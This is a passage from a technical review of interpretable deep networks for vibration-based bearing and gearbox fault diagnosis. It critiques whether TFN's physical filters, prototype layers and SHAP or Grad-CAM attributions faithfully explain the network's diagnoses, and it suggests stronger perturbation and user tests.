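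Both results may be partly due to the network recognising individual bearings. Zou and colleagues drew the fine-tuning windows from the target dataset and tested on the rest of it, so both sets contain windows from the same bearings. Recognising those bearings would also help explain why five examples of each fault raised accuracy from 20% to 96% on XJTU. In a factory, the five examples would have to come from faults the new machine has already had, and the next fault would occur in a different bearing.

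## Does the interpretable part really explain the decision?

The interpretable part explains the decision only partly. A layer of physical filters shows which frequencies can reach the backbone, but the backbone is unconstrained and may not use all of them. Prototypes and logical formulas make the decision step readable, although the features that go into it may not be. The main evidence that TFN's filters explain its diagnoses is that the filters line up with the strongest frequency bands in the data, but a network could pass that test without using those bands. Stronger tests alter part of the signal and measure how the diagnosis changes, and they work just as well on ordinary networks.

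### Reading a layer of filters

Every convolution kernel is a filter, and its Fourier transform gives its frequency response, meaning how strongly it passes each frequency. For a layer of $K$ kernels $w_i$, each $N$ readings long, Chen and colleagues calculate the response of every kernel and then average them:

$$H_i(f) = \left|\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} w_i[n]\,e^{-j2\pi f n}\right|, \qquad H(f) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} H_i(f),$$

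where $f$ is a fraction of the sampling rate. In TFN, the cosine and sine halves of a kernel count as one complex kernel. If $H_i$ is 1 at 3,000 Hz and 0.1 at 1,000 Hz, the kernel passes a tone at the higher frequency ten times as strongly. Free kernels usually have several irregular peaks, while a physical kernel has one, so the average is easier to read.

Chen and colleagues argue that the backbone receives only what the filters let through, so a frequency the filters block cannot affect the diagnosis. They also expect training to move the filters towards "information bands", the bands that carry most of the data's energy. To check this, they trained networks with eight kernels on CWRU recordings made at the highest load, where the spectrum has four such bands.

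The table lists the peaks found in each version of TFN and its percentage accuracy with three backbones. The accuracies come from separate networks with 128 kernels, trained on recordings with four times as many readings per second.

| Kernel | Peaks after training | LeNet | AlexNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest version | All four bands, and two places outside them | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
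| Chirplet | All four bands only | 94.3 | 97.8 | 98.8 |
| Morlet | One faint peak; response hardly changed | 99.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

The chirplet version had the clearest explanation but the lowest accuracy, while the Morlet version had the least clear explanation and the highest accuracy. This is weak evidence of a trade-off between readability and accuracy, because the Morlet kernels are also about ten times as long and the three versions scored about the same in the main experiment. The Morlet result does show that a network can be very accurate without filters that visibly move towards the strongest bands.

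In the thesis, Chen reports that the responses of two other first layers, SincNet and WaveletKernelNet's Morlet kernels, also changed little in training. W-CNN, whose kernels start as wavelets but can then change freely, matched the data's spectrum well, apart from some extra peaks at high frequencies. Constraining the kernels is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for matching the spectrum.

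### Why a matching peak is weak evidence

A filter can pass a band that the backbone ignores. Training moves a filter only if a change in its output would change the loss, so if the backbone gives that output no weight, the filter stays where it started and its peak remains in the average response. The average response therefore can't show whether a filter that hasn't moved is useless or started in the right place.

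The reverse problem arises with the ordinary networks in the experiment. Their first layers gained strength in only one of the four bands, and Chen and colleagues concluded that these layers extract too little information. But most models score close to 100% on this version of the recordings, so the ordinary networks probably either didn't need the other three bands or passed them through the first layer without a visible peak.

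The second possibility is likely, because together these filters block very little. TFN's formula makes each kernel in an eight-kernel layer 15 readings long. At 12,000 readings per second, the simplest kind of kernel passes a band about 1,200 Hz wide, measured at half its peak height. The spectrum spans only 6,000 Hz, so eight evenly spaced filters cover it with overlap.

A chirplet can spread over an even wider frequency range. Chen and colleagues suggest that a chirplet kernel widens its band when there is nothing useful to extract, which removes the stray peaks seen in the simplest version. The average response then looks cleaner, but a wide, flat filter still lets those frequencies into the backbone, so the network may still use a frequency that shows no peak.

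High energy is also a poor guide to diagnostic value. A healthy pump next to the sensor could produce the strongest peak in every recording, and that peak would not help to tell one fault from another. Chen acknowledges this in the final experiments on the planetary gearbox, where some multiples of the meshing frequency may not distinguish the classes and a good network should ignore them. Without a known correct explanation, Chen judges the filters by whether they settle on multiples of the meshing frequency and agree both across backbones and with post hoc attribution.

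The first of these criteria tests whether an engineer would find an explanation plausible, not whether it describes what the network does. If a network has learned something odd, a faithful explanation of it should be odd too. Agreement across backbones has a similar weakness. On the planetary gearbox, TFN's filters settled partly on the sixth and ninth multiples of the meshing frequency with one backbone, and partly on the meshing frequency itself with another. Chen treats a more uniform result as better, but the two networks may really use different frequencies.

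The response also leaves out the rate of the impacts, so it cannot show whether the backbone uses their timing. It is the same for every window, whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, so it cannot explain why the network gave a particular bearing its label.

### When the decision step is readable

A prototype layer does explain individual decisions by showing an engineer how far a window lies from the typical example of each fault. In one of Chen's examples, a healthy window was 0.28 from the healthy prototype and at least 17 from the others listed. Another window, which had lost the third multiple of the meshing frequency to random blanking, was 1.01 from the correct prototype and more than 13 from the next nearest. The blanking did not change the label. It may have made the window less typical, but Chen compared it with windows of other classes, not with the same window before blanking.

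The distances alone don't show which frequencies made a window similar to a prototype, so Chen still needed a post hoc method to connect the interpretable layer's decision to the vibration. That method, Grad-CAM, follows the network's gradients back to parts of the input. It mostly highlighted the meshing frequency and its second harmonic.

The rebuilt prototypes can also mislead. On the same rig, they revealed peaks at 570 and 760 Hz that noise had hidden in the input, which Chen presents as recovering key features that help diagnosis. But both frequencies are multiples of the meshing frequency of a second, downstream gearbox that was healthy throughout. The peaks appear in the prototypes of different classes, so their presence can't identify a fault, although their height might. A prototype shows what a class usually looks like, and much of what it shows may play no part in the decision.

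Logical formulas explain more than averaged filter responses because they give an engineer specific details to question, such as the exact times in Tian and colleagues' formula for inner-ring damage. But even there, an ordinary classifier makes the final decision.

### Changing the signal and measuring the effect

Removing a frequency band from the signal and running the network again directly tests whether the network uses that band. For TFN, one could silence a trained filter and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from silencing another filter of the same width. Chen and colleagues did not include such a test in the TFN experiments.

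Removing a band can fail to reveal its influence when another band carries the same information. Suppose a network reports damage if either band A or band B contains ringing, and a damaged bearing rings in both. Removing either band alone doesn't change the diagnosis, so both seem irrelevant. But adding the ringing from either band to a healthy signal does change it.

SHAP, a widely used post hoc method, handles this by trying a component in every possible combination with the others. The contribution of component $i$, out of $d$ components in the full set $U$, is

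$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq U\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $v(S)$ is the network's average score for a class when the components in $S$ come from the window under study and the rest come from other windows. In the example, if the other windows are all healthy, each band contributes one half. The number of combinations doubles with each added component, so Chen proposes averaging only two cases, removing the component from the full window and adding it to a background window. This shortcut is exact when there are two components.

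On simulated vibration, the shortcut's results for healthy windows had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.89 with SHAP's, where 1 means the same pattern. Simple masking, which only removes components, scored below 0.1. This is because a network recognises a healthy bearing largely by the absence of fault signals, and masking cannot show the effect of a signal that is already absent.

### A simulation with a known answer

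The same simulated data let Chen check attribution against a known fault logic. Each signal had noise as strong as the vibration, plus two series of impacts:

| Series of impacts | Pitch of the ringing | Impacts per second | Appears in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1,500 Hz | 50 | Every class |
| Healthy | Random, 1,000 to 4,000 Hz | Random, 20 to 200 | Healthy |
| First fault | 2,500 Hz | 100 | First fault |
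| Second fault | 3,500 Hz | 125 | Second fault |

An ordinary convolutional network classified 99.98% of the test signals correctly. SHAP showed no useful pattern when applied to the raw readings. When applied to frequencies, it attributed almost nothing to the shared impacts and attributed each fault to its own series. It attributed the healthy label mainly to the absence of both fault series.

The shared impacts would make TFN's filters misleading to interpret. They carry plenty of energy at 1,500 Hz, so a filter that peaks there would pass the matching test even though that band can't separate the classes. Chen used an ordinary network in this experiment, but training TFN on the same signals would be an easy way to find out whether its filters avoid that band.

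Even when the fault logic of the data is known, the network may use a different logic. Each simulated fault has its own pitch and its own rate, and the two always occur together. A network could therefore identify the faults from pitch alone, and an attribution to the combination of pitch and rate would look just as correct. The difference matters on a new machine, where the pitch changes but the rate can still be calculated. A second set of signals that paired each rate with every pitch would show whether the network uses pitch alone or the combination.

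### Do the filters and the attribution agree?

Chen concludes that the different explanations support one another on the planetary gearbox. They agreed only partly for the joint network, whose filters can't show everything it uses because the spectrum bypasses them.

Attribution also has problems on real recordings. On CWRU, inner-ring damage produced strong vibration near 3,540 Hz and ball damage near 3,300 Hz. Attribution by frequency alone counted parts of this region both for and against inner-ring damage in the same window. When Chen split the signal by both frequency and impact rate, the contributions separated cleanly. The filters in TFN's eight-kernel layer are about 1,200 Hz wide, so they could not have separated the two components by frequency either, since these are only 240 Hz apart.

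Another CWRU experiment shows that equally accurate networks can rely on different evidence. A ResNet and a transformer both had nearly 100% accuracy, but for one outer-ring fault with two bands of ringing, the ResNet clearly used both bands while the transformer relied mainly on the higher one. Chen suggests that the transformer's attention mechanism makes its attributions unstable, but the transformer may have needed only one band. An explanation that depends only on the data's spectrum would not have shown this difference.

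### Explanations on new machines and new bearings

A trained filter's response stays the same when the machine changes, but the filter may detect something different. At a new speed, for example, it may pick up a different multiple of a gear's meshing frequency. An engineer who keeps the old label will then explain the filter's output incorrectly, and can't discover the mistake from the response alone.

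Prototypes might give a warning, because the network calculates how far a window lies from each of them. The output probabilities don't show these distances. Squared distances of 40 and 43 give the nearer class the same 95% as the 2 and 5 in the earlier example, although a window that far away resembles neither prototype. A monitor that displayed the distances could flag such windows for inspection, but someone would have to test how often the flags were right.

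Chen reports one encouraging case in which an explanation held up under new conditions. In the bevel gearbox test where the prototype network scored 99.5%, a peak at 1,680 Hz was important in the new condition but weak or hidden in training signals at the same speed. The rebuilt prototypes showed the peak clearly, and Grad-CAM highlighted it in the test signals. But a successful transfer is the least demanding test of an explanation. On two other combinations of speed and load, the network scored 75.0% and 75.4%, about what it would score if it recognised three of the four gear states and always missed the fourth. Explanations of those errors would be more useful to an engineer.

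A readable network should also help people notice when it has learned to recognise individual bearings. Vieira and colleagues found signs of this by inspecting an ordinary network after training. A filter's response alone can't show whether the network has learned the fault or the bearing, because in either case it could peak at the frequency at which one bearing rings.

One of Chen's own attributions may contain an example. A network with perfect accuracy on CWRU recognised a healthy window mainly by a steady component at 360 Hz. Chen links this component to the bearing's balls by multiplying 12 balls by 30 shaft turns a second. But the two ring fault frequencies must add up to the number of balls times the shaft speed, and the thesis's values, 107.55 and 162.45 Hz, total 270 Hz. The bearing therefore has nine balls, and the 360 Hz component must have another source. It could be electrical,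 since 360 Hz is six times the US mains frequency.

If that component appears only in the healthy recordings, the network may have recognised the recording rather than the bearing's condition. But the component could also be present in every recording. Chen rescaled the windows, which would make it look weaker wherever strong impacts take up most of the signal. Testing the network on other healthy bearings would help to decide between these explanations.

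TFN's structure would make a more general test easy. One could turn off each filter in turn and measure accuracy on the bearings used in training and on new ones. If turning off a filter lowers accuracy only on the training bearings, that filter probably carries information about those individual bearings.

### What would help an engineer?

Many papers mention an explanatory method without showing any of its output. Cummins and colleagues discarded 34 articles for this reason while screening for their survey of predictive maintenance, and dropped three more for a similar reason after reading them in full.

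In a study closer to practice, also described by Cummins and colleagues, Steurtewagen et al. trained a set of decision trees to detect faults in gas compressors, used SHAP to find the measurements behind each detection, and checked these against the reports that accompanied the faults. Checking explanations against what people recorded about the real machine gives better evidence than matching them to the signal's own spectrum. The explanations are post hoc, though, and the study shows that they were plausible, not that they improved anybody's decisions.

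Explanations from built-in structure are faster to compute. Finding a filter's response takes one Fourier transform per kernel, and the network already computes prototype distances when it makes a diagnosis. In Chen's simulation, explaining a single window by frequency took 61 seconds with SHAP and 12 seconds with the shortcut. Adding the impact rate raised these times to 657 and 130 seconds. These times would be acceptable before stopping a production line, but too long for continuous monitoring.

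The most useful experiment would give maintenance engineers a mixture of right and wrong diagnoses, some with explanations and some without, and count how many wrong ones they reject, how many right ones they reject, and how often they accept a wrong one because its explanation is convincing. Agreement between filters and spectra does not measure any of these.
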